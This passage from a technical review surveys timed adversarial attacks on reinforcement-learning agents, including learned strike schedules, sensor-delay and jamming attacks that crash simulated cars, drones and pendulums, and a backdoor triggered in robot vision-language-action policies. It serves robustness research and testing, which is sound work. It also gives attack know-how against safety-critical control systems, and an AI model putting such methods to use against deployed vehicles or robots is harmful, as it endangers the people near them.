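In the antagonist of Sun and colleagues, one network outputs both p, which determines whether to strike, and a′, the action the strike tries to make the victim take. With a budget of three strikes in an episode of several hundred steps, a′ affects the game only three times. At every other step a′ is unused, but the training algorithm still adjusts the network as though a′ had contributed to the result. These adjustments average out to roughly zero, but they add a lot of noise.

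*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2023) splits the attacker's policy into one part that decides whether to strike and another that chooses which wrong action to induce. According to *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024), the method also clips and pads the recorded episodes to reduce the effect of having so few strikes. Instead of crafting a new perturbation for each strike, the attacker takes one from a prepared set of universal perturbations, which work on many inputs and reliably induce the intended action.

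In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) let their attackers decide only the timing of the disturbance, which was a blank observation, a smoothed one or an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.3. They proposed two ways to choose the steps to attack.

Yang and colleagues' white-box attacker learns during the attack and needs no training episodes. It uses a version of the preference score in which every action has a weight. All weights start at 1, and after each step the attacker multiplies the weight of action a by exp(−ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small constant. Actions that keep getting high Q-values gradually lose influence on the score. Yang and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee of how closely the weighted average follows the best single action in hindsight, but it doesn't limit the number of strikes or ensure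 that the agent's return falls.

The black-box attacker is a separate policy. The training method samples sets of network parameters from a probability distribution, runs an episode with each, and shifts the distribution towards the sets that scored best. The score is the negative absolute value of the victim's reward, which is an odd choice. In one test environment, the victim gains 1 for collecting a yellow banana and loses 1 for a blue one. The attacker loses 1 in either case, so its training discourages it from making the victim collect blue bananas, which is one of the most useful errors it could cause.

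In that environment, a DQN victim's average return was 12.1 without an attack, 10.8 with random timing, 6.9 with Lin and colleagues' rule, 7.4 with the black-box attacker and 3.2 with the white-box one. The order was similar for a robot arm and a small self-driving car, and the weighted score did more damage than the original preference score in all six comparisons. However, Yang and colleagues capped random timing at 40 strikes per episode and did not report attack rates for the other methods, so some of the differences could come from some methods striking more often.

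The attacker's training goal can also include stealth directly. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an attacker to be effective and hard to notice, and introduces a measure that scores an attack on both.

### Driving agents and hard budgets

Most work on learned schedules since 2024 concerns simulated driving. *Less is More* returned to a hard budget and let the antagonist see the number of strikes remaining, which had previously been hidden. The antagonist also sees the traffic around the car and the action the victim is about to take. It outputs a switch that controls whether it strikes, along with a "lure" action for the victim to take.

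The reward also differs. Fan and colleagues reward the antagonist for collisions and other safety violations, because an attacker that just minimises the victim's reward may settle for sudden braking, which makes the ride slow and uncomfortable but not dangerous. In left turns at an intersection without traffic lights, the antagonist caused collisions in more than 90% of episodes with about three strikes in most of the traffic conditions tested.

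They also report that attack efficiency rose by at least 130% compared with an attack that has no limit on strikes. In their 2025 work, they compute efficiency as the collision rate multiplied by exp(−0.05n), where n is the average number of strikes. At the same collision rate, an attack with three strikes would score nearly four times as high as one with 30. An attack could therefore be 130% more efficient than the unlimited attack while causing fewer collisions.

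Each training episode ends as soon as the antagonist's budget of strikes runs out, so that the data don't fill up with steps at which it can do nothing. In the published pseudocode, the episode ends immediately after the last strike, so the antagonist gets no reward if that strike causes a crash two steps later. It therefore has a reason to hold back its last strike unless the strike is certain to cause a crash at once.

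A strict budget also makes learning harder. An untrained antagonist strikes at poor moments, uses up its budget and rarely sees a collision to learn from. To try to solve this, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, collected 250,000 samples from successful attacks and trained an "expert" policy to imitate them. A new antagonist then learns by reinforcement, with a penalty for straying from the expert that shrinks as the antagonist's results improve.

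With a budget of four strikes, the collision rates were:

| Scenario | Victim | Trained from scratch | Guided by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | PPO | 55% | 64% |
| Left turn | SAC | 72% | 81% |
| Left turn | TD3 | 39% | 81% |
| Merging | PPO | 83% | 83% |
| Merging | SAC | 70% | 70% |
| Merging | TD3 | 66% | 56% |

SAC and TD3 are training algorithms for real-valued actions. Guidance helped most in the left turn against the TD3 victim, where the results of attackers trained from scratch varied greatly between runs. Without that case, the averages are 69% and 71%, so the expert seems mainly to protect against a failed training run.

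Against the PPO victim, the expert caused collisions in 51% of left turns but only 16% of merges. An antagonist trained from scratch on merging caused collisions in 83% of merges with the same budget. For merging, learning when to attack by imitating successful attacks from several traffic scenarios was evidently much less effective than training on merging directly.

In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) apply the separation of decisions to cars with several sensors. Their attacker replaces one sensor's reading with its reading from ten steps earlier, so that the camera image no longer matches the car's speed and route data. This doesn't require computing a perturbation. The attacker has one output for whether to strike and another for which sensor to target. Training updates the sensor choice only at steps where the attacker struck, which removes the noise from choices that weren't used. After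 the last strike, the simulation can continue for a while so that delayed crashes still count.

The attacker could strike up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. Against a PPO driver, the attack raised the collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6% with an average of 24 strikes. Delaying a random sensor at random steps took nearly 30 strikes and produced a collision rate of 4.0%, while delaying both sensors at random steps produced 12.0%. A driver built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text, crashed in 62% of episodes under the learned schedule and in no more than 2% under random delays. Here the attacker could delay only the images, so the choice of sensor can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that timing matters, although the strikes are not rare, since they occur at about half the steps.

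The learned schedule of delays was not always the stronger attack. Xiong and Chang compared it with an attacker that also learns its timing but adds computed noise instead. Against a SAC driver, the collision rates were close, at 18.2% for delays and 16.8% for noise. Against a driver trained to withstand perturbed observations, noise caused collisions in 32.2% of episodes and delays in 18.6%, so good timing did not make up for a type of disturbance that the driver handled well.

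Both papers describe their attackers as black-box because the attackers don't need the victim's parameters to choose when to attack. But before deciding whether to alter an observation, the attacker needs to know what action the victim would take on the clean version. In practice, this means querying the victim twice at some steps or running a copy of it. *Sharpening the Spear* also computes its perturbations by following gradients through the victim's policy for 50 iterations, so only its timing is black-box.

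### The cost of learning a schedule

All of these antagonists need a large number of interactions with the victim or a copy of it:

| Work | Environment | Antagonist's training | Victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | MuJoCo | 8 million frames | Not given |
| Yu and colleagues | Atari | 10 or 200 million frames | 200 million frames |
| Fan and colleagues, 2025 | Driving | 512,000 steps | 14,000 steps |
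| Xiong and Chang | Driving | 800,000 steps | 235,000 (SAC) or 440,000 (PPO) steps |

In the driving experiments, learning when to attack took more training than learning to drive. The 2025 antagonist trained for 512,000 steps, about 37 times as many as its victim. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps, so this amounts to at least 17,000 drives. Xiong and Chang's attacker needed at least 16,000. The expert in *Sharpening the Spear* doesn't reduce the amount of training, because the guided antagonist also trained for 512,000 steps and the demonstrations came from antagonists that also had to be trained.

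These totals cover a single antagonist. Sun and colleagues trained one for each budget, and an attacker who penalizes each strike instead may have to train several before one learns to strike at the desired rate. Each strike during training also needs a perturbation, which is slow to compute with the Carlini-Wagner method, whereas delaying a sensor reading takes almost no computation.

An attacker can't train an antagonist this way on a car in traffic, because each successful attack would cause a crash. The attacker needs a simulator and a copy of the victim that behaves like the original. A developer testing its own agent already has both, and Yu and colleagues consider their method more feasible in that setting. The developer can train antagonists with different penalties for each attack and see which steps they attack.

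## Timing in continuous control and short consecutive bursts

Robots and vehicles pose a different timing problem from video games. A Pong agent chooses from a short list of actions, so a perturbation either changes its choice or does nothing. A walking robot outputs a torque for each joint, and almost any perturbation shifts those torques a little, so fragility is a matter of degree. Xiong and Chang state that if a policy's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, moving the observation a distance d can move the action by at most Ld.

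A small shift in the victim's action usually does little harm. If the victim already takes the best action and Q is smooth, Q is flat around that action, so the value lost in one step grows roughly with the square of the shift. The victim also observes the result at the next step and can correct it.

Consecutive wrong actions can still do a lot of damage, because a body keeps moving after a push. Suppose each wrong action adds one unit of speed in the same direction. After n of them, the body is 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 units off course, which is 55 units for ten pushes. If the attacker spaces out the ten pushes and the victim cancels the extra speed after each one, the body ends up only 10 units off course, or less if the victim also steers back.

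Unstable robots are an exception, since one that has tipped too far will fall without further perturbation. This may be why Sun and colleagues' antagonist needed to perturb only one to five steps in MuJoCo, which they estimate to be at most 20 milliseconds.

### The Tentative Frame Attack

In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) designed a timed attack specifically for continuous control. Their Tentative Frame Attack is based on the idea that the same kind of perturbation has different effects at different steps. It crafts perturbations with a fixed method, while a separate strategy learns which frames to attack by interacting with the victim. They report that this attack did more damage than perturbing every frame.

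Yu and colleagues used a decision tree to show how perturbing every step can keep the victim away from the worst outcome. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid where the routes to a reward of +1 and a penalty of −1 both require a right turn at the same square. An untargeted attack, which only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, makes that turn less likely, so the attacker would do better not to perturb the agent there.

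In another grid, however, no schedule for the untargeted attack leads the victim to the penalty, because the penalty lies in a direction the victim wouldn't take with or without the attack. The paper classes Lin and colleagues' attack as untargeted, although their attacker aims for the victim's least preferred action. Even that action doesn't necessarily lead to the worst outcome.

An attacker who can choose the induced action can avoid both problems by aiming for the action the victim was about to take at any step that is best left alone. With well-chosen targets, perturbing more steps can therefore never reduce the damage. If a timed attack does more damage than a uniform attack, the uniform attack must be inducing the wrong actions at some steps. The Tentative Frame Attack's advantage over perturbing every frame is thus partly evidence that its fixed perturbation method was far from optimal.

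*Understanding Adversarial Attacks* instead improves the choice of target actions. The attacker first trains a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. Qiaoben and colleagues report that this produced the lowest returns in the vast majority of their MuJoCo and Atari environments. An attacker without a tight budget may therefore gain more from better target actions than from better timing.

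### One short run of consecutive steps

Krish and Rahmati limit their attacker to a single short window of consecutive steps because they see two practical problems with attacking at scattered critical moments. The attacker must be able to alter the victim's input at arbitrary times during the episode, and doing enough damage in so few steps often requires complex methods that take too long to compute.

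Restricting an attack to a window of consecutive steps leaves far fewer possible schedules than letting the attacker scatter the same number of steps. In a 1,000-step episode, an attacker can scatter five perturbed steps in about 8.25 trillion ways, but a five-step window has only 996 possible starting points. A developer with a simulator could try all 996. During a live episode, the attacker's only timing decision is when to start.

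The SequΛ attack borrows ideas from the critical-moment methods but perturbs consecutive time steps within a window. In MuJoCo environments with real-valued states and actions, attacks in brief windows drastically reduced the victims' performance and were as effective as attacks on non-consecutive steps. Momentum probably explains why scattered attacks sometimes did too little damage in these experiments, since a victim that gets clean observations between perturbations can correct the effect of each one before the next.

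A window of five consecutive steps is one possible choice of five steps, so the best choice of any five steps does at least as much damage as the best window. If perturbing scattered steps fails where a window succeeds, the problem is the rule used to choose them. A rule that scores each step separately ignores how perturbations at different steps combine. Searching for the best window is useful because it captures some of this combined effect and is much simpler than searching over all sets of steps.

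The attacker no longer has to return to the victim's input several times, but it must still follow the episode to choose a good starting point. An attacker who gets access at a random time would have a much harder task.

### Jamming a controller

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, studied how much it helps an attacker to wait for a good starting point. Their attacker jams a controller's commands and doesn't alter observations. During jamming, the motor repeats the last command it received. The attacker decides when to jam and for how long, but can't control which wrong command the motor repeats.

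The systems were a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) and a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Time advanced in ticks of 0.04 seconds, or 0.05 for the pendulum. One controller was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed formula that computes a correction from the system's state at every tick. The learned attacker, a DQN agent, could jam for up to eight ticks per decision.

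Haroon and colleagues compared it with two simple rules. A greedy jammer blocked commands for eight ticks whenever a one-tick forecast showed the system moving further from balance. A periodic jammer alternated bursts of four ticks with gaps, whatever the system was doing. Against the LQR controller, the average jamming time in episodes that ended in a crash was:

| System | Learned jammer | Greedy jammer | Periodic jammer |
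|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.14 s | 1.08 s | 1.40 s |
| CartPole | 0.88 s | 0.89 s | No crashes |
| Quadrotor | 0.76 s | 2.07 s | 1.99 s |

The learned jammer crashed all three systems in every episode. The greedy jammer crashed the pendulum in 87% of episodes, CartPole in 95% and the quadrotor in 58%. The periodic jammer crashed the pendulum in only 3% of episodes, so its average for that system is based on very few episodes.

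On the pendulum and CartPole, the learned jammer started at the first tick of every episode and kept jamming until the crash. Haroon and colleagues also tested a single block of jamming that always began at the first tick. This block had to last 30 ticks to crash at least 95% of episodes on either system. The learned jammer needed 34 ticks on the pendulum and 35 on CartPole to crash the same share, so learning the schedule did not reduce the number of jammed ticks.

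On the quadrotor, by contrast, a block starting at the first tick crashed only 91% of episodes even when it lasted 80 ticks, while the learned jammer needed 31 ticks to crash 95%. Because the learned jammer typically waited just one tick before starting, its advantage came from how it arranged its jamming, which it split into an average of 1.79 blocks. The drone can crash by tilting too far, drifting sideways or leaving its permitted height range, and Haroon and colleagues attribute the value of learned scheduling to these multiple ways of failing.

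They also give a mathematical reason to keep jamming without a break. Let V be a weighted sum of the squares and products of the system's deviations from balance, so that V is 0 at balance and grows as the system moves away. In the linear approximation they use, one jammed tick multiplies V by at most G², where G depends on the system. A working controller shrinks V by at least a factor of e^(−λτ) over a clean interval of length τ, where λ measures how fast it corrects errors. After N jammed ticks,

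V at the end ≤ V at the start × G^(2N) × the product of e^(−λτ) over all clean intervals.

Each clean gap between jammed ticks lowers this limit on the growth of V, so the limit is highest when the N jammed ticks are consecutive. For the pendulum, G is 1.22, and five consecutive jammed ticks can multiply V by up to 7.3. If four clean gaps separate those ticks and the controller cuts V by 30% in each gap, the limit falls to about 1.75.

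The formula only gives an upper bound on the damage. It implies that a crash takes at least 9 jammed ticks on the pendulum, 3 on CartPole and 5 on the quadrotor, but the single blocks needed 30, 30 and more than 80 ticks to crash 95% of episodes. The formula therefore doesn't prove that one block is always best in practice, and the learned jammer often used two blocks on the quadrotor.

Waiting doesn't help against LQR, apparently because the controller brings the system closer to balance in the meantime, so a later attack has further to push it. The attacker's reward may also have encouraged an early start. The attacker received +1 whenever V rose and −1 otherwise, which penalized waiting even when it would have reduced the jamming time. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that this reward encourages continuous jamming near balance.

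Despite that reward, the attacker learned to wait on CartPole when the controller acted less often. The other controllers in the study were self-triggered, meaning they decide how long to hold each command before sending a new one. Against one that sent a command every 0.32 seconds on average, the learned jammer needed 0.40 seconds of jamming, compared with 0.91 for the greedy rule and 0.61 for the periodic one. In one episode it waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted partway toward failure, then jammed continuously until the crash.

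Learning when to jam didn't always help against self-triggered control, however. On the pendulum, the learned jammer still needed no less jamming than the greedy rule. On the quadrotor, periodic bursts beat the learned jammer against two of the three self-triggered controllers, needing 0.60 and 0.64 seconds of jamming instead of 1.07 and 1.24. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the bursts happened to coincide with the controllers' update times.

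Against the third, the learned jammer needed 0.65 seconds and the periodic one 0.92. When Haroon and colleagues retrained the learned jammer with random noise in its observations, it needed only 0.47 to 0.63 seconds, even though the noise in some runs was larger than the typical starting deviations. The jammer therefore didn't need a precise view of the drone's state.

Jamming results don't apply directly to perturbed observations. A jammer can only remove corrections, while an attacker who alters observations may be able to induce a chosen wrong torque. That makes a single well-timed perturbation more powerful, especially when the victim is near a state it can't recover from.

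### Perturbing every nth frame

*ARB4WM* perturbs observations on fixed schedules, so consecutive and spaced perturbations can be compared. Zhang and colleagues tested agents from the Dreamer family, which carry a memory from one observation to the next, on four simulated control tasks performed from camera images. The benchmark used five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent, such as its action choice, value estimates or memory.

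The robustness score averages the agent's return over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.12 and divides it by the maximum return of 1,000. Size 0 counts in the average, so an agent that earned nothing under any actual attack could still score up to 0.17. Averaging over the five attacks gives these scores for two of the agents, where lower means more damage:

| Perturbed frames | Share of frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
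|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Of the three schedules that perturb half of the frames, the early block did the most damage, followed by alternating frames and then the late block. In the attack on the agents' predictions of their own memory state, the early block also did more damage than the late one to all four agents tested.

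Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' memory, which early perturbations can corrupt for the rest of the episode. Early errors may also do more damage because they have longer to affect the return. If an agent drops an object or loses its balance early, it can lose reward in both halves of the episode, even if its memory is intact. Clearing the agent's memory at the halfway point, after the early attack stops, would help separate the two explanations.

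In the spaced attacks, the agents recovered from most of the damage when they had three clean frames between perturbed ones, but a single clean frame left much of it in place. With every second frame perturbed, R2-Dreamer scored 0.92 under random noise and 0.18 lower under the deliberate attacks. With every fourth frame perturbed, the attacks lowered its score by only 0.02 more than noise did. Halving the number of perturbed frames therefore cut the extra damage to about a ninth for R2-Dreamer and about a quarter for Dreamer-InfoNCE.

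Because these schedules are fixed, the weak result from perturbing every fourth frame shows only that an attacker who can perturb just a few frames shouldn't space them evenly.

### Robot policies that act in chunks

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Many of them use action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before the policy uses a new observation. An attacker who perturbs a single observation can therefore cause a burst of wrong actions. If each chunk has eight actions, that may mean eight consecutive errors.

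*SilentDrift* (2026) tested this weakness with a backdoor, a response that the attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. This differs from attacking a fixed victim, but the timing results are still relevant. The attack succeeded substantially more often when the robot used chunks of four actions instead of one action at a time, and longer chunks added less. Activating the backdoor only during the robot's final approach to an object, when precision matters, was enough to make the task fail. Activating it later was less effective because the remaining movement was too short for the error to build up.

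*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a similar danger over longer periods. Tiny perturbations or brief pauses that are harmless on their own can accumulate and cause failure. Such an attack depends more on its duration than on any single critical moment.

Other attackers concentrate on the beginning of a movement. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, trained a network to predict how far an attacker should shift a robot arm's action at each frame to cause a safety violation. A large predicted shift usually means the movement has just begun, so their adaptive attack perturbs frames more often at the start than near the end.

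The attack framework was tested on two policies, ACT and Baku, with 20 runs in each of nine scenarios. Its average success rate was 52% in cases involving dangerous tools near a person, 67% in those involving excessive speed and 50% in those involving forbidden collisions. These rates describe the framework as a whole, so they don't show how much the adaptive choice of frames contributed.

The difference from *SilentDrift* probably comes from the attackers' goals. Steering a knife towards a person takes a sustained change of direction, which is easier to establish early, whereas a small error near the end is enough to make a gripper miss an object.

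Some attacks can also prolong their own effect. *FreezeVLA* (2025) points out that when an attack makes a robot move wrongly, the camera's view often changes and the perturbation soon stops working. An attack that makes the robot freeze keeps the view the same, so the perturbation stays effective and the attacker doesn't need to adapt it to new images.

Damage can also outlast the attack. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, robots in two sets of simulated tasks often failed to recover after an adversarial patch disappeared from view. The experiments included controls matched for how much of the view the patch covered, the size of the action errors, or their persistence in one direction, but these didn't explain the effect. Later interventions recovered less of the lost performance. A short attack can therefore be enough to make a robot fail if nobody corrects its effects soon afterwards.

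Xiong and Chang made a vision-language driver crash by delaying its camera images at well-timed moments, using about 27 strikes per episode. Against the same driver, an attacker that learned when to add computed noise used nearly 30 strikes and caused collisions in only 2% of episodes, the same rate as with no attack. Xiong and Chang's analysis also suggests that a delay should do more harm in fast-changing traffic than on an empty road, because an old image misleads the driver more when the scene has changed a lot since the camera recorded it.

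### When to wait and when to keep going

How much timing matters depends on how quickly the victim recovers compared with how quickly an error becomes irreversible. If a controller can cancel each error before the next perturbation, as with the LQR pendulum and CartPole, the attacker needs a sustained burst, and exactly when it starts may matter little. Timing matters more when the victim is briefly close to failure, as in TORCS, where one steering error near a corner was enough for the critical point attack. It can also matter when the controller updates rarely or when the task has a short stage that demands precision, such as grasping an object.

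Haroon and colleagues varied the length of a block that always began at the first tick, while Zhang and colleagues moved a block that always lasted half an episode. An experiment that varied the start and length of a burst independently would measure the effect of each directly. Testing every start with bursts of one, two, four and eight steps would show how many fewer steps an attacker needs to perturb when the burst is well timed.

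## How few steps suffice and where the damage concentrates

In published work, the number of steps an attacker must perturb ranges from one to about half an episode. Much of this variation arises because researchers counted different things and defined success differently.

| Attack | Victim and task | Perturbation size | Access | Reported count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, preference score | DQN and A3C, five Atari games | 0.007 (L∞) | White-box | 25% of steps, averaged over games | Same return as the uniform attack |
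| *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, value threshold | A3C, Pong | 0.001 (L∞) | White-box | About 120 frames per episode | Far more damage than 125 evenly spaced frames |
| Qu and colleagues, entropy | DQN, Breakout | One pixel, any brightness | Queries only | 6 frames per episode | Return falls from 224 to 13.7 |
| Qu and colleagues, entropy | PPO, Breakout | One pixel, any brightness | Queries only | 27 frames per episode | Large fall in return |
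| Sun and colleagues, critical point | A3C, Pong and Breakout | No stated limit | White-box | 2 steps | One missed ball |
| Sun and colleagues, critical point | DDPG, TORCS | No stated limit | White-box | 1 step | Usually a crash or loss of control |
| Sun and colleagues, antagonist | PPO, four MuJoCo tasks | No stated limit | White-box | 1 to 5 steps per episode | Large fall in return |
| Yu and colleagues, learned schedule | DQN, Pong | 0.01 (L∞), newest image only | White-box | 3.9% of steps | Every point lost |
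| Yu and colleagues, learned schedule | DQN, three other Atari games | 0.01 (L∞), newest image only | White-box | 10% to 18% of steps | 72% to 96% of return lost |
| Xiong and Chang, learned delays | PPO, driving | Sensor reading ten steps old | Queries only | 24 of at most 50 steps | Collision rate rises from 6.8% to 35.6% |

Attacks that perturb the fewest steps tend to have the smallest effects or to target tasks in which one error ends the episode. The perturbation size ε also varies tenfold among the L∞ attacks alone. A larger ε lets the attacker succeed at more steps, so step counts are hard to interpret without knowing ε.

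### From a lost point to a lost game

The two steps in Pong make the victim lose one point out of 21. Sun and colleagues don't say that they count steps per point for the planning attack, but their other figures suggest it. When they reran the preference-score attack, it needed at least six steps in Pong, with a reported attack rate of 9.0%. If both numbers describe the same attack, the episode lasted about 67 steps. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a full game lasted about 2,500 steps, or roughly 105 per point. In Breakout, five steps at a rate of 4.5% imply an episode of about 111 steps. Qu and colleagues' Breakout episodes averaged 535 frames over five lives, or 107 per life.

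At two steps per miss, the 21 misses of a 0–21 loss take 42 perturbed steps, or 1.7% of a 2,500-step game. The same conversion for the other attacks gives:

| Attack in Pong | Steps per point | Steps per game | Share of 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical point (Sun and colleagues) | 2 | 42 | 1.7% |
| Antagonist (Sun and colleagues) | 3 | 63 | 2.5% |
| Learned schedule (Yu and colleagues) | About 4.6 | About 98 | 3.9% |
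| Preference score (rerun by Sun and colleagues) | 6 | 126 | 5.0% |

Before the conversion, the critical point attack seems to need about a fiftieth as many steps as the learned schedule, but after the conversion it needs a little under half as many.

These totals assume that every attempt succeeds. If 20% of attempts failed and each failure gave the victim the point, the critical point attacker would need about 26 attempts and 52 perturbed steps, and the victim would lose about 5–21.

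Counting steps per game instead of per life changes the ranking in Breakout. Two steps per life come to ten per game, more than the six frames that Qu and colleagues needed against their DQN agent with a much simpler timing rule and a single pixel. The preference score's five steps per life come to 25 per game, close to the 27 frames they needed against PPO. The comparison isn't fair because the victims and perturbations differ, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of planning in Breakout.

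### A rate with a moving denominator

The attack rate is the number of perturbed steps divided by the length of the attacked episode, which the attack itself can change. Suppose an attacker perturbs one step in a TORCS episode that would otherwise last 400 steps. The attack rate is 0.25% if the car recovers and finishes, but 0.93% if it crashes at step 107. The successful attack therefore looks nearly four times as intrusive as the failed one, although both perturb one step.

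An attack can also prolong an episode, as when the spacecraft in Lunar Lander hovered until time ran out. The longer episode lowers the attack rate even though the attacker perturbed no fewer steps. Reporting the number of perturbed steps and the length of an unattacked episode would avoid both problems.

Episode length also varies between studies of the same game. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, perturbing every tenth frame of Pong took 125 perturbations, so those episodes lasted about 1,250 frames, half as long as those in Yu and colleagues' study. The same 120 perturbed frames would be almost 10% of the shorter game and 5% of the longer one.

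The 25% figure from Lin and colleagues is an average over games as different as Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, so it doesn't predict what share of time steps an attacker must perturb in any one of them.

### What one perturbed step changes

Most of the Atari victims in the table receive the last four images as a stack. If the attacker alters an image before it enters the stack, the altered image is part of the input for four decisions. Altering n images in a row affects n + 3 decisions, and altering every fourth image affects every decision at an attack rate of only 25%. The effect probably weakens after the first decision, because the image moves to a position in the stack for which the attacker didn't compute the perturbation.

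An attacker with access to the finished stack of four images can alter all four for one decision and leave the next decision clean. Yu and colleagues allow changes only to the newest image, which they consider more realistic. Their equations still compute the next state from the unaltered one, so the altered image wouldn't carry over as it would if someone had tampered with the camera. The A3C victim in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* takes a single 42 × 42 pixel image as input, so there are no earlier images in the input to carry over.

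The wrong decision can also come long after the perturbed step. In the time-bomb attack, Zhao and colleagues alter one image to change an action several steps later. The count of altered images is one, even though the victim may act differently at many later steps.

The environment can also carry out a different action from the one the victim chose. Yu and colleagues used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A quarter of the perturbations that fool the network therefore have no immediate effect. When the game does carry out a wrong action, it may repeat it at the next step, so an induced action still runs for one step on average. However, an attack that depends on an exact sequence of actions becomes less reliable.

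Some studies replace the victim's action directly instead of perturbing its input. Yu and colleagues did this in their decision tree, and Grushin and colleagues did it to measure how much each moment matters. Step counts from such studies assume that every perturbation would cause the intended error. If a perturbation works 90% of the time and failures are independent, an attack that needs five errors in a row succeeds 59% of the time.

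### Decisive states and fragile states

Even with consistent units, a low step count may mean that a few errors greatly reduce the return in that task, or that the network's actions are easy to change at the critical steps.

A state's decisiveness is the largest one-step cost, V(s) − min Q(s, a′), over all wrong actions a′. It depends on the environment and on how the victim plays after the error. Its fragility depends on how the network responds to altered observations and on ε, but not on the reward. With F(s) again as the set of actions the attacker can induce, the most one strike in s can gain is

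max over a′ in F(s) of [V(s) − Q(s, a′)].

This is small if no action in the state costs much, and also if the only costly actions lie outside F(s).

The attack's success depends heavily on how many states are both decisive and fragile. Suppose that in a 2,500-step game, 125 states are decisive and 1,000 are fragile. If the two properties are unrelated, about 50 states have both, which is enough for the 42 perturbed steps in the Pong calculation. If the network is especially stable in decisive states, only five might have both, and the attacker couldn't cause enough misses even with perfect timing.

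An agent can strongly prefer one action and still be easy to attack. For small changes, the L∞ perturbation needed to reverse the ranking of two actions is roughly the difference between their scores divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in that difference's input gradient. If the scores in one state differ by 2 and the sum is 400, a perturbation of 0.005 is enough. In another state, where the scores differ by only 0.2 but the sum is 10, the attacker needs 0.02. An attacker limited to perturbations of ε = 0.01 can therefore reverse the ranking only in the first state, even though the agent's preference is stronger there.

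Kos and Song plotted how their Pong agent's action changes as one image moves in the adversarial direction and in a random perpendicular direction. The plot was a patchwork of different actions, even after they merged actions that do the same thing. It covers only one frame, so it can't show whether decisive frames are more fragile than others, but it illustrates that a network's choices needn't be separated by a single boundary.

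The black-box attacks of Yu and colleagues probably failed in Riverraid because the substitute's perturbations didn't cause many errors. Errors that do little damage can't explain the failure, because the white-box attacks succeeded in the same game against the same victim.

### Why Pong takes fewer steps than Space Invaders

Yu and colleagues trained antagonists for 10 million frames, and those that attacked at all perturbed 5% to 16% of steps in Pong and 26% to 77% in Space Invaders. Much of this gap came from the attackers' limited training, so it is weak evidence that damage is far more concentrated in Pong. A Space Invaders antagonist trained for 200 million frames perturbed only 10.3% of steps and left the victim with a return of 104, lower than in any of the shorter runs.

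The low penalty per strike also inflated the early figures. At 0.001, the penalty for a thousand strikes equalled one unit of the victim's reward, so the antagonist had little incentive to be selective. Striking more often did not clearly lower the victim's return, which was 202 when 50% of steps were perturbed, 140 at 72%, and 254 at 77%. The standard deviations ranged from 125 to 153.

In Seaquest, more strikes did more damage. The fully trained antagonist perturbed 13.5% of steps and reduced the agent's return to 362, while one with a lower penalty per strike and much less training perturbed 39.8% and reduced it to 84. The useful moments to attack may be more spread out in that game, though a fully trained antagonist with the lower penalty might reach the same result with fewer strikes.

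Lin and colleagues give sparse rewards as a reason an attacker needn't perturb every step. In Pong, for example, a reward arrives only about once in 105 steps. But sparse rewards alone don't make decisive steps rare. If a lock gives one reward after 100 correct digits and resets after any error, every step is decisive, whereas hardly any step is decisive in a corridor with one reward at the far end, where the agent can undo a wrong step by stepping back. Decisive steps are rare in Pong because the paddle has to be in the right place at only one moment per rally, and the victim can correct most earlier errors in time.

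An irreversible failure does more damage the earlier it happens. If a car earns reward evenly over 400 steps, it loses 75% of its return by crashing at step 100 but only 5% by crashing at step 380, so an attacker should look for the earliest dangerous moment. In Pong, a miss loses one point whether it happens early or late, except for the miss that ends the game. The damage is therefore spread across rallies, though within each rally it comes from a few steps.

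In Space Invaders, an attack can cause both kinds of loss, because the victim earns points in small amounts throughout the game and can also lose a life to enemy fire. This may be why attackers found more strikes useful in this game, but nobody has separated the two effects.

The damage also depends on how well the victim recovers. Grushin and colleagues found that their APE-X agent in Pong could stay "confused" after a run of random actions, sometimes losing one point during the run and another after it ended. In some cases the second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. Missing one ball in Pong doesn't force a player to lose the next rally, so the second loss reflects a weakness in the policy.

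### Measuring the loss at each step

The most direct way to measure how concentrated the damage is would be to perturb one step, let the episode finish, record the lost return, and repeat for every step. Plotting the losses from largest to smallest would show whether a few steps account for most of the damage. The losses can't simply be added up, however, as the decision tree of Yu and colleagues shows.

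In TORCS, Sun and colleagues tested 200 steering angles at each step of one trajectory and recorded whether the car crashed. The results show when a steering error is dangerous and how large it has to be. However, they cover only one drive and don't measure losses smaller than a crash.

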